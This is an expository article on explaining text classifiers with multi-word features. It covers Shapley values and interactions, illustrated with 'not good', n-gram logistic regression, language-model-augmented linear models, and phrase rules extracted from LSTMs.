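# Explaining text classifiers with multi-word features

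## Multi-word features and why one word's score can mislead

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, spam and ordinary mail, or true and false claims. Most tools for explaining a classifier's prediction give each word in the text a score. But a word's meaning depends on the words around it. "Good" is praise in "a good film" and part of a complaint in "not good", and a single score for "good" cannot express both. A multi-word feature is a unit of explanation that contains more than one word. An explanation with such features can give a score to "not good" as a unit, or to the joint effect of "not" and "good".

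The difficulty begins in language itself. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) reports that human ratings of phrases often differ markedly from ratings of the words inside them. The effect of negation also depends on the negator. On average, "will not be" shifted the ratings by 0.41 more than "never" did. Neural networks owe much of their accuracy to how they handle such combinations. But as Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) point out in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, the most popular explanation methods score each feature by itself. Their first example is "not good".

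### From class scores to word scores

A classifier turns a text into one number per class. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) call these numbers unnormalised prediction scores; another common name is logits. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and a further step can convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To explain a prediction, an analyst picks one score, usually that of the predicted class, and works out how much each part of the text raised or lowered it. That amount is the part's attribution.

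Masking is a direct way to get attributions. The analyst removes a word or replaces it with a neutral symbol, reruns the classifier and records the change in the output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, replaced the word's numerical representation with zeros, while Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, deleted the word. Covert, Lundberg and Lee showed in *Explaining by Removing* (2020) that 26 explanation methods are variations on this procedure. The methods differ in how they remove features, which aspect of the model's behaviour they measure, and how they combine the measurements into a score. All of them depend on the classifier behaving sensibly on texts with missing words, which it may not do.

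The value function v(S) is the classifier's output when the words in a set S stay in the text and all the others are masked. So v(nothing) is the output for a fully masked text, and v(all words) is the output for the original. The notation comes from cooperative game theory, where S is a group of players (here, words) and v(S) is the payoff they can secure together.

### "Not good", worked through

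In the following example, a classifier scores the sentiment of the two-word text "not good". Scores are positive for favourable texts and negative for unfavourable ones. The numbers are invented.

| Words left unmasked | v(S) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| not | −0.5 |
| good | 2 |
| not good | −1.5 |

Adding "good" to an empty text raises the score by 2, but adding it to a text that already contains "not" lowers the score by 1, from −0.5 to −1.5. Both are correct measurements of the word's contribution, so a method that gives each word a single score can report only one of them or a blend of the two.

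The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players, is the best-known blend. Imagine adding the words one at a time in random order and noting how much the output changes as each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With two words there are two orders:

- good: (2 + (−1)) / 2 = +0.5
- not: (−0.5 + (−3.5)) / 2 = −2

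The two values add up to −1.5, which equals v(not good) − v(nothing). This property, called efficiency, holds for every text. Dhamdhere and colleagues recall that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency together with three other conditions: interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature with no effect gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each model. As the example shows, simpler ways of scoring words lack efficiency.

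| Way of scoring a word | not | good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the word to an empty text | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Remove the word from the full text | −3.5 | −1 | −4.5 |
| Shapley value | −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

However, a correctly calculated score can still be unclear. A reader who sees "good: +0.5" can't tell that "good" adds 2 on its own, subtracts 1 beside "not", and never adds 0.5.

The loss is easier to see with a second invented classifier, for which v(nothing) = 0, v(not) = −2, v(good) = 0.5 and v(not good) = −1.5. Here "good" always adds 0.5 and "not" always subtracts 2, regardless of the words around them. The classifier does not handle negation and treats "not" as just a mildly negative word. Yet its Shapley values are −2 and +0.5, the same as the first classifier's, so these scores cannot show whether a classifier handles negation.

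The same problem occurs in trained models. Jin and colleagues give the example of "not interesting". Removing "interesting" makes the sentence less negative, so the removal method gives the word a negative score, and Shapley values spread the phrase's negative effect over both words. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) gives an example from a Yelp review that contains the phrase "used to be my favorite". The methods compared there consistently ranked "favorite" as neutral or highly negative, although the word was strongly positive in a logistic regression on the same kind of data, with a weight in the 93rd percentile. A negative score may be calculated correctly, since removing "favorite" from that phrase may well make the text less negative, but it doesn't show that the word is negative in general.

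### Phrase scores and interactions

What the word scores lose, an interaction records. For two words a and b, with everything else masked, it is

I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(nothing).

The interaction is a single extra number that distinguishes the two classifiers above. For the first, it is −1.5 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 = −3, so the pair scores 3 points lower than the separate effects of its words would predict. For the second, it is −1.5 + 2 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, because the separate effects of the words add up to the pair's score.

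Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023), in *The Weighted Möbius Score*, explain how this number relates to the Shapley value, which divides every interaction equally among the words that take part in it. In "not good" the interaction is −3, so each word receives −1.5, which moves "good" from 2 to 0.5 and "not" from −0.5 to −2. The interaction of three words is their joint effect minus the three single effects and the three pairwise interactions, and the Shapley value gives each word a third of it. Game theorists call these quantities Harsanyi dividends. Summed over all groups of words, including single words, they equal the difference between the output for the full text and the output for the empty one.

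A phrase score measures the total contribution of a group of words, S, taken together. In its simplest form, it is v(S) − v(nothing), which is −1.5 for "not good" in both invented classifiers. An interaction is only the portion of that total that the phrase's smaller parts do not account for.

A phrase's score and its interaction can even have opposite signs. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each score −2 alone and −3 together (invented figures). The phrase score is −3, but the interaction is −3 + 2 + 2 = +1, because the second word lowers the score by less than it would alone. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses a review with "bad" and "awful" to argue against presenting the positive number to readers as the pair's attribution. Its method, Archipelago, therefore uses interactions to find groups of words that belong together, then reports a phrase score for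 each group. Tsai and colleagues report interactions because these isolate the effect of the combination. Both choices are defensible, but they measure different things. A phrase score shows which way "bad, awful" pushed the prediction, but not whether the effect depended on the words appearing together.

Interactions in trained models follow the same pattern as those in the invented examples. Tsai and colleagues trained BERT, a neural language model, to classify film reviews from their first two sentences. It was right 82% of the time. In a review that began by saying the writer had never forgotten the film, "never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but their interaction was +0.818. "Only" and "good" each had a positive score, and their interaction was −0.375. The interaction in "appalling waste" was +0.357 although the review was hostile, which looks like the same overlap as in "bad,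 awful". Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld masked BERT's internal representations of words in sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film-review sentences with sentiment labels. They found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", which were each negative, and a negative interaction between "jolly" and "surprise", which were each positive.

Some of this overlap can come from the scale of the output rather than from the language. If two words each add 2 to a classifier's logit, starting from 0, they have no interaction on the logit scale. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50 for the empty text, 0.88 for either word alone and 0.98 for both, which gives an interaction of 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. The first word already brings the probability close to 1, so the second can raise it only a little. Tsang and colleagues define Archipelago on logits, whereas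 the reviews model in *Faith-Shap* predicts probabilities, so the sizes of their interactions are not directly comparable.

In longer texts the surroundings matter as well. Let T be a set of other words that stay unmasked. The interaction of a and b in that context is

v(T, a, b) − v(T, a) − v(T, b) + v(T),

and it can change with T. Archipelago averages the squares of two such measurements, one with all the other words present and one with all of them masked, to decide whether a pair interacts. The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues averages over random orders of the words and takes as context whatever comes before both members of the pair. On a classifier of film reviews, this index brought out negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", where one pair of words accounted for 0.778 of the total change in the score. Two methods can thus give different figures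 for the same pair without either being wrong.

### Which groups of words, and how many

Writers use "multi-word feature" for different kinds of units. An n-gram is a sequence of n adjacent words, such as the bigram "not good", and counts as the same feature wherever it appears. A span is one occurrence of an n-gram in a particular text. Adjacent words are easy to read, and a short span often contains both a negation and the words it negates.

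The words in a multi-word feature need not be adjacent. In "not, in my view, a good film", "not" and "good" are five places apart. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee note in *Explaining Explanations* (2020) that the most strongly interacting pairs in a sentence may not be neighbours. Allowing features to include distant words captures these interactions, but a pair of isolated words can be hard to interpret. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives an example from fact-checking, where a classifier compares a claim with a piece of evidence. An explanation that uses word pairs may link "USA" with "California", while one that uses pairs of spans can link "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County", which a reader understands immediately.

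The players in the value function can also be larger units, such as whole clauses or sentences. The analyst masks each sentence as a block, so a text of five sentences has only 32 combinations to test. Sentence scores can still mislead in the same way as word scores, because sentences can share credit too. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld measured how three sentences of worked example in a prompt helped a chatbot join the last letters of two names. Across 77 cases in which the model failed without the example, the opening sentence alone was always enough, giving it an average phrase score of 1.000. Its average Shapley value was only 0.407, because the other sentences could provide much of the same help.

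The choice of shape also decides how many candidates there are. A text of 100 words contains:

| Candidate features | Number |
|---|---|
| Spans of any length, single words included | 5,050 |
| Pairs of words, adjacent or not | 4,950 |
| Triples of words | 161,700 |
| All subsets, the empty one included | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ |

The number of spans stays manageable because each span is defined by its first and last words. Computing v once for every span takes an afternoon at most, and all pairs take just as little time if the other words stay masked. Computing v for every subset is infeasible because it would take some 40 million billion years at a million classifier runs per second. Exact Shapley values generally need every subset, since each value averages over every context in which a word might appear. Tsai and colleagues had to limit themselves to 15-word texts, with 32,768 subsets each,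 to compute exact interactions as a benchmark.

Every practical method therefore samples or restricts the search, and each restriction relies on an assumption about language. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) considers only neighbouring spans when it computes an interaction, on the assumption that words interact mainly with their neighbours. Such a method may overlook the long-distance pairs just described. Dhamdhere and colleagues first selected a few words with high individual scores and looked for interactions among those. This greatly reduces the computation, but a word that adds 2 in one context and subtracts 2 in another can average zero and be excluded before its interactions are examined. Later methods search for scattered combinations more efficiently, provided that only a few of them matter.

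### Faithfulness, plausibility and the deletion test

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An explanation that highlights "not good" in a review classified as negative is highly plausible, but it is unfaithful if the classifier actually reacted to the name of an actor who appears mostly in bad films. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and explains its prediction.

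Phrases read more naturally than single words, so explanations made of phrases tend to seem more plausible, whatever the classifier computes. Human approval cannot show whether an explanation is faithful to the classifier, because people who already knew how the classifier worked would not need the explanation. However, Jacovi and Goldberg observe that heat maps with one colour per word assume that different parts of the text contribute independently, and this assumption fails wherever words interact. A method that reports interactions can do better in those cases, but researchers still have to show that the classifier uses the interactions it reports.

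Evaluators usually check an explanation with the deletion test. They mask the features that the explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output for the predicted class drops. A large drop counts in the explanation's favour. Sun describes this test, known technically as comprehensiveness, and a companion test, sufficiency, which keeps only the top-ranked features and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Evaluators often repeat the deletion for several amounts of text and average the results, so that the score doesn't depend on one arbitrary cut-off.

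For the first "not good" classifier, the Shapley values rank "not" first by size. Masking "not" moves the score from −1.5 to 2, a shift of 3.5 points that overturns the negative prediction, whereas masking "good" moves it by only 1. The word scores therefore pass the test easily, even though they hide how the two words combine. The test checks whether an explanation identifies the influential words, but does little to check whether it describes their influence correctly. Comparisons between words and phrases need particular care, since deleting the top-ranked phrase removes more text than deleting the top-ranked word. Unless the test allows the same number of words to be deleted for both explanations, it favors the phrases.

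### One prediction or a whole model

Everything so far concerns a single text. Covert, Lundberg and Lee point out in a companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), that the function behind an explanation can describe either an individual prediction or the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. For a phrase p, Jin and colleagues write the whole-model version as an average over all texts x that contain p:

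average of [output for x − output for x with p masked].

Such an average can reveal patterns that no single text would show, such as a classifier treating "not bad" as an insult wherever it appears. It can also hide exceptions. If "good" raises the score in most reviews, its average effect will be positive, which hides the reviews where it follows "not". Longer phrases are also rare, so there may be few texts to average over. Jin and colleagues address this by using a language model to generate plausible text around the phrase.

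The two kinds of explanation are almost the same for linear classifiers. A linear classifier gives each feature the same weight in every text, so if "not good" is one of its features, we can read that bigram's weight directly from the model.

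## Linear classifiers built on n-grams

A linear classifier's weights are a faithful explanation of its predictions because the classifier uses them to make those predictions, but they can still be hard to read.

The usual linear classifier for text is logistic regression. It counts how often each feature occurs in a text, multiplies each count by a fixed weight, or coefficient, and adds up the results:

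score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₚcₚ

Here c₁ to cₚ are the counts of the p words, bigrams and trigrams in the classifier's vocabulary, w₁ to wₚ are their weights, and b is a constant. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into the probability of the positive class. Training finds weights that fit the labels of the training texts, usually with a penalty that discourages large weights.

With invented weights and b = 0, the prediction for "not good" looks like this:

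| Feature | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| good | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| not good | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Score | | | −1.5 |

A score of −1.5 gives a probability of 18% that the text is positive. Without the bigram, the score would be +1.5 and the probability 82%. These weights reproduce the first "not good" classifier from the previous section, and the bigram's weight, −3, is the interaction calculated there.

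Changing the two word weights could fix that one error, but no choice of single-word weights can handle negation in general. A classifier that uses only single words needs a negative weight for "not" to rate "good" as positive and "not good" as negative, but a positive weight to rate "bad" as negative and "not bad" as positive. Bigrams remove the contradiction, but only for adjacent words. "Not very good" does not contain the bigram "not good", and no trigram in "not a very good film" contains both "not" and "good".

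### What n-grams add to accuracy

*Baselines and Bigrams* (Wang and Manning, 2012) compared single words with words plus bigrams in three linear classifiers, namely naive Bayes, a support vector machine and a hybrid of the two. On six datasets of opinionated text, adding bigrams raised accuracy in all 18 comparisons. The support vector machine's accuracy rose from 86.95% to 89.16% on full-length film reviews from IMDB and from 76.2% to 77.7% on single sentences from reviews. Some of the other gains were not statistically significant. Logistic regression performed similarly to the support vector machine.

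The results differed for sorting newsgroup posts by topic, where the effect of bigrams ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 0.5. Wang and Manning attribute this to topics often having keywords that are sufficient alone, whereas sentiment depends on modified verbs and nouns. Trigrams slightly lowered accuracy. Fürnkranz (1998), in *A Study Using n-gram Features for Text Categorization*, had found a similar limit with a rule-learning program, for which sequences of two or three words helped most and longer ones reduced performance.

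In 2018 *Beyond Word Importance* found logistic regression less accurate than LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time. On Yelp reviews, logistic regression with n-grams had an error rate of 5.7%, against 4.6% for the LSTM. On SST, logistic regression with single words reached 83.2% accuracy, against 87.2% for the LSTM. The smaller gap on Yelp may not be due to n-grams, because Yelp also had 560,000 training reviews with an average length of 160 words, while SST consists of short sentences. The paper's purpose was interpretation, and the models had little tuning.

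### Large vocabularies and rare phrases

A language with 10,000 words allows 10¹² trigrams. Real texts contain only a tiny fraction of them, but even that fraction is large. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, counted the n-grams in several training sets. A set of 8,530 sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes contained:

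| Length | Different n-grams |
|---|---|
| One word | 16,631 |
| Two words | 93,921 |
| Three words | 147,426 |

Most of the trigrams (93%) appeared only once, so the training data provide almost no information about them. If a trigram's one appearance was in a favourable review, training tends to raise its weight, whatever the phrase means. A new review will also contain many trigrams that the classifier has never seen, and these normally get a weight of zero.

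Having many features also makes a classifier hard for people to understand, even though they can inspect every weight. In *Interactive Semantic Featuring for Text Classification*, Jandot, Simard and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers to recognise web pages about health and about music. After they compressed the classifiers as far as they could with negligible loss, each still had about 7,000 weights. The 100 largest were easy to interpret, but beyond those it was very difficult to predict what adding or removing a word would do.

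One response is to let the training procedure choose a small number of phrases of any length. Ifrim, Bakir and Weikum (2008), in *Fast logistic regression for text categorization with variable-length n-grams*, did this without first listing all the candidates. Miratrix and Ackerman (2015), in *Conducting sparse feature selection on arbitrarily long phrases in text corpora*, describe how the search works. At each step, the program looks for the phrase whose weight would reduce the training error fastest. Every text that contains "not good" also contains "not", so the program can use the errors on the "not" texts to calculate the most that any longer phrase beginning with "not" could contribute. If that maximum is below the best candidate found so far, the program skips all of those longer phrases. The method also allows phrases with gaps that any word can fill.

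Miratrix and Ackerman extended this method to summarise reports of workplace deaths and serious accidents. They labelled the reports on one hazard as positive and all others as negative, and took the selected words and phrases as the summary. For methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, the summary included "bathtub" and "stripper", which pointed to a real pattern of worker deaths related to refinishing bathtubs, at least 14 since 2000. The quality of the summaries depended on rescaling the counts, because a penalty on large weights otherwise favours common phrases. Earlier work had shown that without proper rescaling a summary can become uninformative while the classifier stays just as accurate.

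### Shared credit among nested n-grams

Equally accurate models can have even larger differences between their coefficients when one feature contains another. Suppose the word "good" occurs in the training texts only after "not", "very" or "a". Then the count of "good" always equals the sum of the counts of "not good", "very good" and "a good". Training can lower the weight of "good" by 3 and raise the weight of each of the three bigrams by 3 without changing any prediction. In the invented example below, "not" has a weight of −0.5 in both sets of weights, and "very" and "a" have a weight of 0.

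| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "good" | 2 | −1 |
| Weight of "not good" | −3 | 0 |
| Weight of "very good" | 1 | 4 |
| Weight of "a good" | 0 | 3 |
| Score for "not good" | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Score for "very good" | 3 | 3 |
| Score for "a good" | 2 | 2 |

Someone reading set A would conclude that "good" is praise and that "not" reverses it, while someone reading set B would conclude that "good" is mild criticism and that the phrase "not good" has no importance. The two classifiers agree on every training text, and they will agree on new texts unless "good" follows a word it never followed in training. For example, neither set has a weight for "surprisingly" or for the bigram "surprisingly good", so set A gives that phrase a score of 2 and set B gives it −1.

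The penalty on large weights narrows the choice by the size of the weights, not by their meaning. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights selects a third set, with 1 for "good", −2 for "not good", 2 for "very good" and 1 for "a good". A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, the kind that produces short lists of phrases, does not select a single set, because the absolute weights sum to 6 both in set A and in a set where "good" has a weight of exactly 0.

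Adding up the weights of all the n-grams inside a phrase is safer. For "not good", this total, called the phrase score, is −1.5 in both sets of weights. The interaction differs between the sets because it depends on the output for "good" alone. The two sets give different outputs for that text, which never occurs in the training data. The same caution applies when researchers use n-gram coefficients to evaluate explanations of neural networks, as *Beyond Word Importance* does.

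### Phrases that replace their words

A program can avoid nested features by first cutting the text into words and phrases so that each word belongs to only one feature. Anastasopoulos and Williams (2017) did this in *A Computational Framework for Multi-Modal Social Action Identification* to find reports of protest and violence on Twitter. They labelled 22,626 tweets by hand and trained a naive Bayes classifier for each of four kinds of action, including the use of force by groups.

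Naive Bayes calculates each feature's weight separately, from how often the feature occurs in each class. The contribution of a phrase to the decision is

f × (log₁₀ P(phrase | positive) − log₁₀ P(phrase | negative)),

where f is the number of times the phrase occurs. A phrase that is ten times as frequent in tweets about group violence as in other tweets therefore adds 1 each time it appears.

In Anastasopoulos and Williams's study of tweets from the 2014 Hong Kong protests, "tear gas" ranked fifth among the features that marked tweets as reports of force by groups. The phrase names a weapon for controlling crowds, but on their own "tear" may refer to crying or ripping, and "gas" to fuel. If the features were single words, the weight of "gas" would combine its use in "tear gas" with its other uses. If the features were nested, so that "tear," "gas" and "tear gas" were all included, a naive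 Bayes classifier would count the evidence from one mention of tear gas three times.

The example makes a good case for readability but not for accuracy, because Anastasopoulos and Williams reported no comparison with a classifier based on single words. The explanation also depends on the program that splits the text, because the classifier has no weight for a phrase that the program misses.

### Weights from a language model

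Cutting up the text does not help with phrases that are too rare to estimate. For that problem Singh and colleagues proposed Aug-Linear, which borrows knowledge about rare phrases from a language model. It works in four steps:

1. A program extracts the n-grams from each training text.
2. A language model, in most of the experiments BERT, converts each n-gram separately into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
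3. The program adds up the embeddings of all the n-grams in a text.
4. Logistic regression learns one weight for each position in the summed embedding.

The coefficient of an n-gram is w · φ(n-gram), where φ(n-gram) is its embedding and w is the list of learned weights. Adding trigrams does not lengthen w, so training estimates no more weights than before. Two phrases with similar embeddings also receive similar coefficients, even if one never occurred in the training texts. After training, a table of coefficients replaces the language model, and a prediction is again a sum of coefficients.

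Singh and colleagues tested the method on financial news, film reviews and tweets. SST2 is the version of SST with two classes.

| Test accuracy (%) | Financial news | Rotten Tomatoes | SST2 | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary n-gram counts | 85.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 |
| BERT embeddings of single words | 86.4 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 87.2 |
| Aug-Linear | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

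The second row is the most informative comparison for multi-word features because it uses the same kind of embeddings without phrases. Adding phrases raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.4 points. As the n-grams grew longer, Aug-Linear's accuracy rose, while that of ordinary n-gram counts levelled off or fell. BERT itself, trained further on each task and applied to whole sentences, remained 4 to 6 points ahead. Part of that gap matters little in practice, since Aug-Linear can classify the texts on which it is confident and leave the rest to BERT. When each model classified half of the texts, accuracy fell by only about half a point on average.

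The coefficients also agreed better with the human sentiment ratings that SST provides for phrases. The classifier was not trained on these ratings. On single words and bigrams, the rank correlation between coefficients and ratings was 0.63 for Aug-Linear and 0.39 for ordinary bigram counts. The same Aug-Linear model also produced coefficients for trigrams, which it had never used in training. Their correlation with the ratings was 0.71, compared with 0.49 for a baseline trained on trigrams. "Not bad" had a positive coefficient, although "not" and "bad" each had a negative one.

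The coefficients are therefore plausible as well as faithful, but nested n-grams still make them harder to interpret. A text with "not bad" also contains "not" and "bad", whose negative coefficients count too, so the bigram's positive coefficient is only part of the phrase's effect. The shared list w does prevent training from moving weight freely between "good" and the bigrams that contain it. But because the coefficients now come from BERT, a reader can see that a phrase counts as positive but has to look inside a neural network to find out why.

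### Larger feature sets

More training data can also supply weights for missing n-grams, without a neural network. In *Enhancing glass-box methods for part-of-speech tagging and text classification*, Suvanto (2025) noticed that a linear classifier was more accurate on reviews when it had weights for a larger share of their n-grams. Suvanto therefore trained one set of weights on 20,000 IMDB reviews and another on about 20 million Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The final classifier averages the two weights when an n-gram occurs in both sets, and otherwise uses the Rotten Tomatoes weight.

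Accuracy on the IMDB test reviews rose from 89.48% to 92.47%, while the best neural methods in the thesis's comparison reached 96.5%. Wang and Manning's hybrid classifier had already reached 91.22% on the same dataset in 2012, using bigrams and no outside reviews, so the gain over older work is smaller. The method also requires a thousand times as much labelled text, which makes it of little use in fields where such text is scarce. For Macedonian, which has few resources of this kind, Kochovska, Kavšek and Vičič (2025) instead gave logistic regression and support vector machines additional features based on hand-checked word lists.

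Every feature's contribution to a prediction by Suvanto's classifier is visible, and some of the weights are odd. "Great" and "terrible" had weights of 1.49 and −2.24 before the extension and 1.06 and −1.56 after it, so replacing one word with the other still does not simply reverse the score. In one favourable review, a sentence complaining about the camera work contributed −9.46, which caused the classifier to label the whole review negative. The extension reduced that contribution to −6.92 and, together with changes to the other sentences' contributions, corrected the prediction. Suvanto suggests that words such as "not" and "very" should modify the weights of the features around them instead of having fixed weights. A purely linear classifier cannot do this, so it needs a separate coefficient for every phrase that "not" reverses.

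## Phrases read out of LSTM and convolutional classifiers

Thousands of numbers together determine how a neural network treats a phrase such as "not good", and the same numbers affect every other phrase. The network therefore has no table of phrase weights to look up, and a list of the phrases that matter to it must be derived from its arithmetic. *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (Murdoch and Szlam, 2017) does this for LSTMs and builds a simple classifier from the resulting phrases. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) identifies which n-grams a convolutional network responds to and which it rules out.

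### One factor per word in an LSTM

An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, has a memory, the cell state, that it updates after each word. The memory is a list of numbers. When word t arrives, a forget gate fₜ sets how much of each number survives, and the word adds new information nₜ:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + nₜ

The gate takes values between 0 and 1, which depend on the current word and on the words before it. After the last word, T, the network passes the memory through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplies the result by an output gate o. The score of a class is a weighted sum of the numbers that come out:

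class score = w · [o × tanh(c_T)]

The simplest way to divide this score among the words is to record how much the memory changed as each word arrived. Since the memory starts at zero,

tanh(c_T) = [tanh(c₁) − tanh(c₀)] + [tanh(c₂) − tanh(c₁)] + … + [tanh(c_T) − tanh(c_T₋₁)].

Everything on the right cancels except tanh(c_T), so the class score is a sum with one term per word. To get probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each class score and divides by the total over all classes. Raising e to a sum gives a product, so every word has one factor for each class:

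βⱼ = exp(w · [o × (tanh(cⱼ) − tanh(cⱼ₋₁))])

A factor of 2 doubles the class's number before the division, and a factor of 1 leaves it unchanged.

This split is exact, but it doesn't account for what happens to a word's information after the LSTM reads the word. The invented example below uses the text "great but dull" and a memory that is a single number. It leaves out tanh and the output gate for simplicity.

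| Word | Forget gate | New information | Memory afterwards | Change in memory | Part left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | – | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0.1 |
| but | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| dull | 1 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The last two columns both add up to the final memory of −0.7. But the changes in memory give "great" a contribution of +1, although the gate erased nine tenths of it one word later. Murdoch and Szlam therefore multiplied each word's new information by all the forget gates that come after it:

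eⱼ = nⱼ × fⱼ₊₁ × fⱼ₊₂ × … × f_T

These contributions add up to the final memory c_T. Murdoch and Szlam turned them into factors using the same cancelling sum as before, replacing cⱼ with the running total e₁ + … + eⱼ.

Both sets of factors multiply to exactly the same class score, so exactness is no reason to prefer either. Murdoch and Szlam preferred the version with forget gates because simple differences marked many irrelevant words as important. When they asked an LSTM which actors starred in the film *West Is West*, the forget-gate version picked out "it stars" and the actor's name and gave most other words a factor of 1, while the factors from simple differences varied widely from word to word. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, later made the same criticism of simple differences, which assume that all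 earlier evidence carries over at every step.

In the example, the corrected factors still give "but" zero, even though it erased "great". Its effect appears only as a smaller score for "great". The factors also depend on reading order. If two words each leave 1 in the memory, tanh gives the earlier word 0.76 and the later one 0.20, whereas Shapley values would give each of them 0.48.

### From factors to a list of rules

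To score a phrase, Murdoch and Szlam multiply the factors of its words and average the product over all the places where the phrase occurs:

S₁(phrase) = average product for class 1 / average product for class 2

Suppose "great food" occurs in two reviews. Its words together multiply the positive class's number by 3 in one review and by 2 in the other, an average of 2.5. They multiply the negative class's number by 0.4 and 0.6, an average of 0.5. The phrase then scores 2.5 / 0.5 = 5 for the positive class and 1/5 for the negative class. Murdoch and Szlam keep the larger score and label the phrase with the matching class, so "great food" is labeled positive with a score of 5. This score applies to the phrase as a whole and does not measure the interaction between its words.

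There are too many phrases to score every one, so the program scores only runs of consecutive words whose factors are all above 1.1. This can miss a phrase that has a neutral word in the middle.

The final step turns the phrases into a classifier. It searches a new text for each phrase in order of score, and the first one it finds determines the class. For Yelp reviews, the top positive phrases included "definitely come back again" and "hidden gem", and the top negative ones included "worst customer service ever" and "not worth the money". For SST, the top phrases included "well worth your time" and "never catches fire".

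Murdoch and Szlam also tried the method on WikiMovies, a set of more than 100,000 film questions paired with Wikipedia articles. The LSTM predicts whether each name in an article answers the question. The extracted phrases all end in a slot for the name, as in "written by" followed by any name. For comparison, Murdoch and Szlam built rule lists from the simple differences and from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's embedding.

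| Test accuracy (%) | Yelp | SST | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Rules, with forget gates | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Rules, without forget gates | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Rules from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

Including the forget gates raised accuracy by about 5 points on Yelp and WikiMovies. On SST it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, or about 22 of the 1,821 test sentences, which is too few to mean much. Murdoch and Szlam note that the methods differ more on Yelp because longer texts offer more chances for a false alarm. SST sentences are short, so fewer words come between a phrase and the end of the text.

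The rules came closest to the LSTM's accuracy where the wording is formulaic. On questions about a film's director, the rules were 86% accurate and the LSTM 88%, but on questions asking for descriptive tags, the figures were 44% and 58%. Overall, the WikiMovies rules came within 2 points of the best earlier system, a neural network with 76.2% accuracy.

The rules are weak classifiers of reviews. The logistic regressions in *Beyond Word Importance* were 7 to 8 points more accurate on Yelp and SST, and can also be inspected. The case for the rules therefore depends on how well they describe the LSTM. Their accuracy is only indirect evidence of that, because Murdoch and Szlam compared the rules' predictions with the correct labels, not with the LSTM's predictions. The accuracies of the rules and the LSTM on Yelp imply that the two disagree on between 8.8% and 18.2% of the reviews.

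### "Is a great" and the rest of the sentence

Murdoch and Szlam list SST sentences that the LSTM classified correctly and the rules did not. In one, the reviewer writes that the film's topic "is a great subject for a movie" but that Hollywood has squandered the opportunity. The rules matched "is a great" and returned "positive". They made the same mistake with "witty dialogue" in a review that went on to criticise how the film treated that dialogue. They made the opposite mistake when a reviewer called a film a gorgeous, breathtaking mess, matching "mess" and returning "negative".

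Extracting the rules loses information at two points. First, a later "but" can lower the LSTM's forget gate and shrink the factor for "great", but the phrase score averages over every sentence that contains the phrase, and most sentences with "is a great" are favourable. Second, the rule list stops at the first match, so criticism later in the sentence cannot outweigh it. A linear classifier would add up the evidence from both halves of the sentence.

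Recent work on a different kind of network suggests that rules need to include exceptions. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from GPT-2 small, a language model that predicts the next token. The rules describe signals inside the model's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text. Pairs of tokens, such as "If" followed later by "then", accounted for much of this activity, and about 100 such pairs were enough to describe most signals well.

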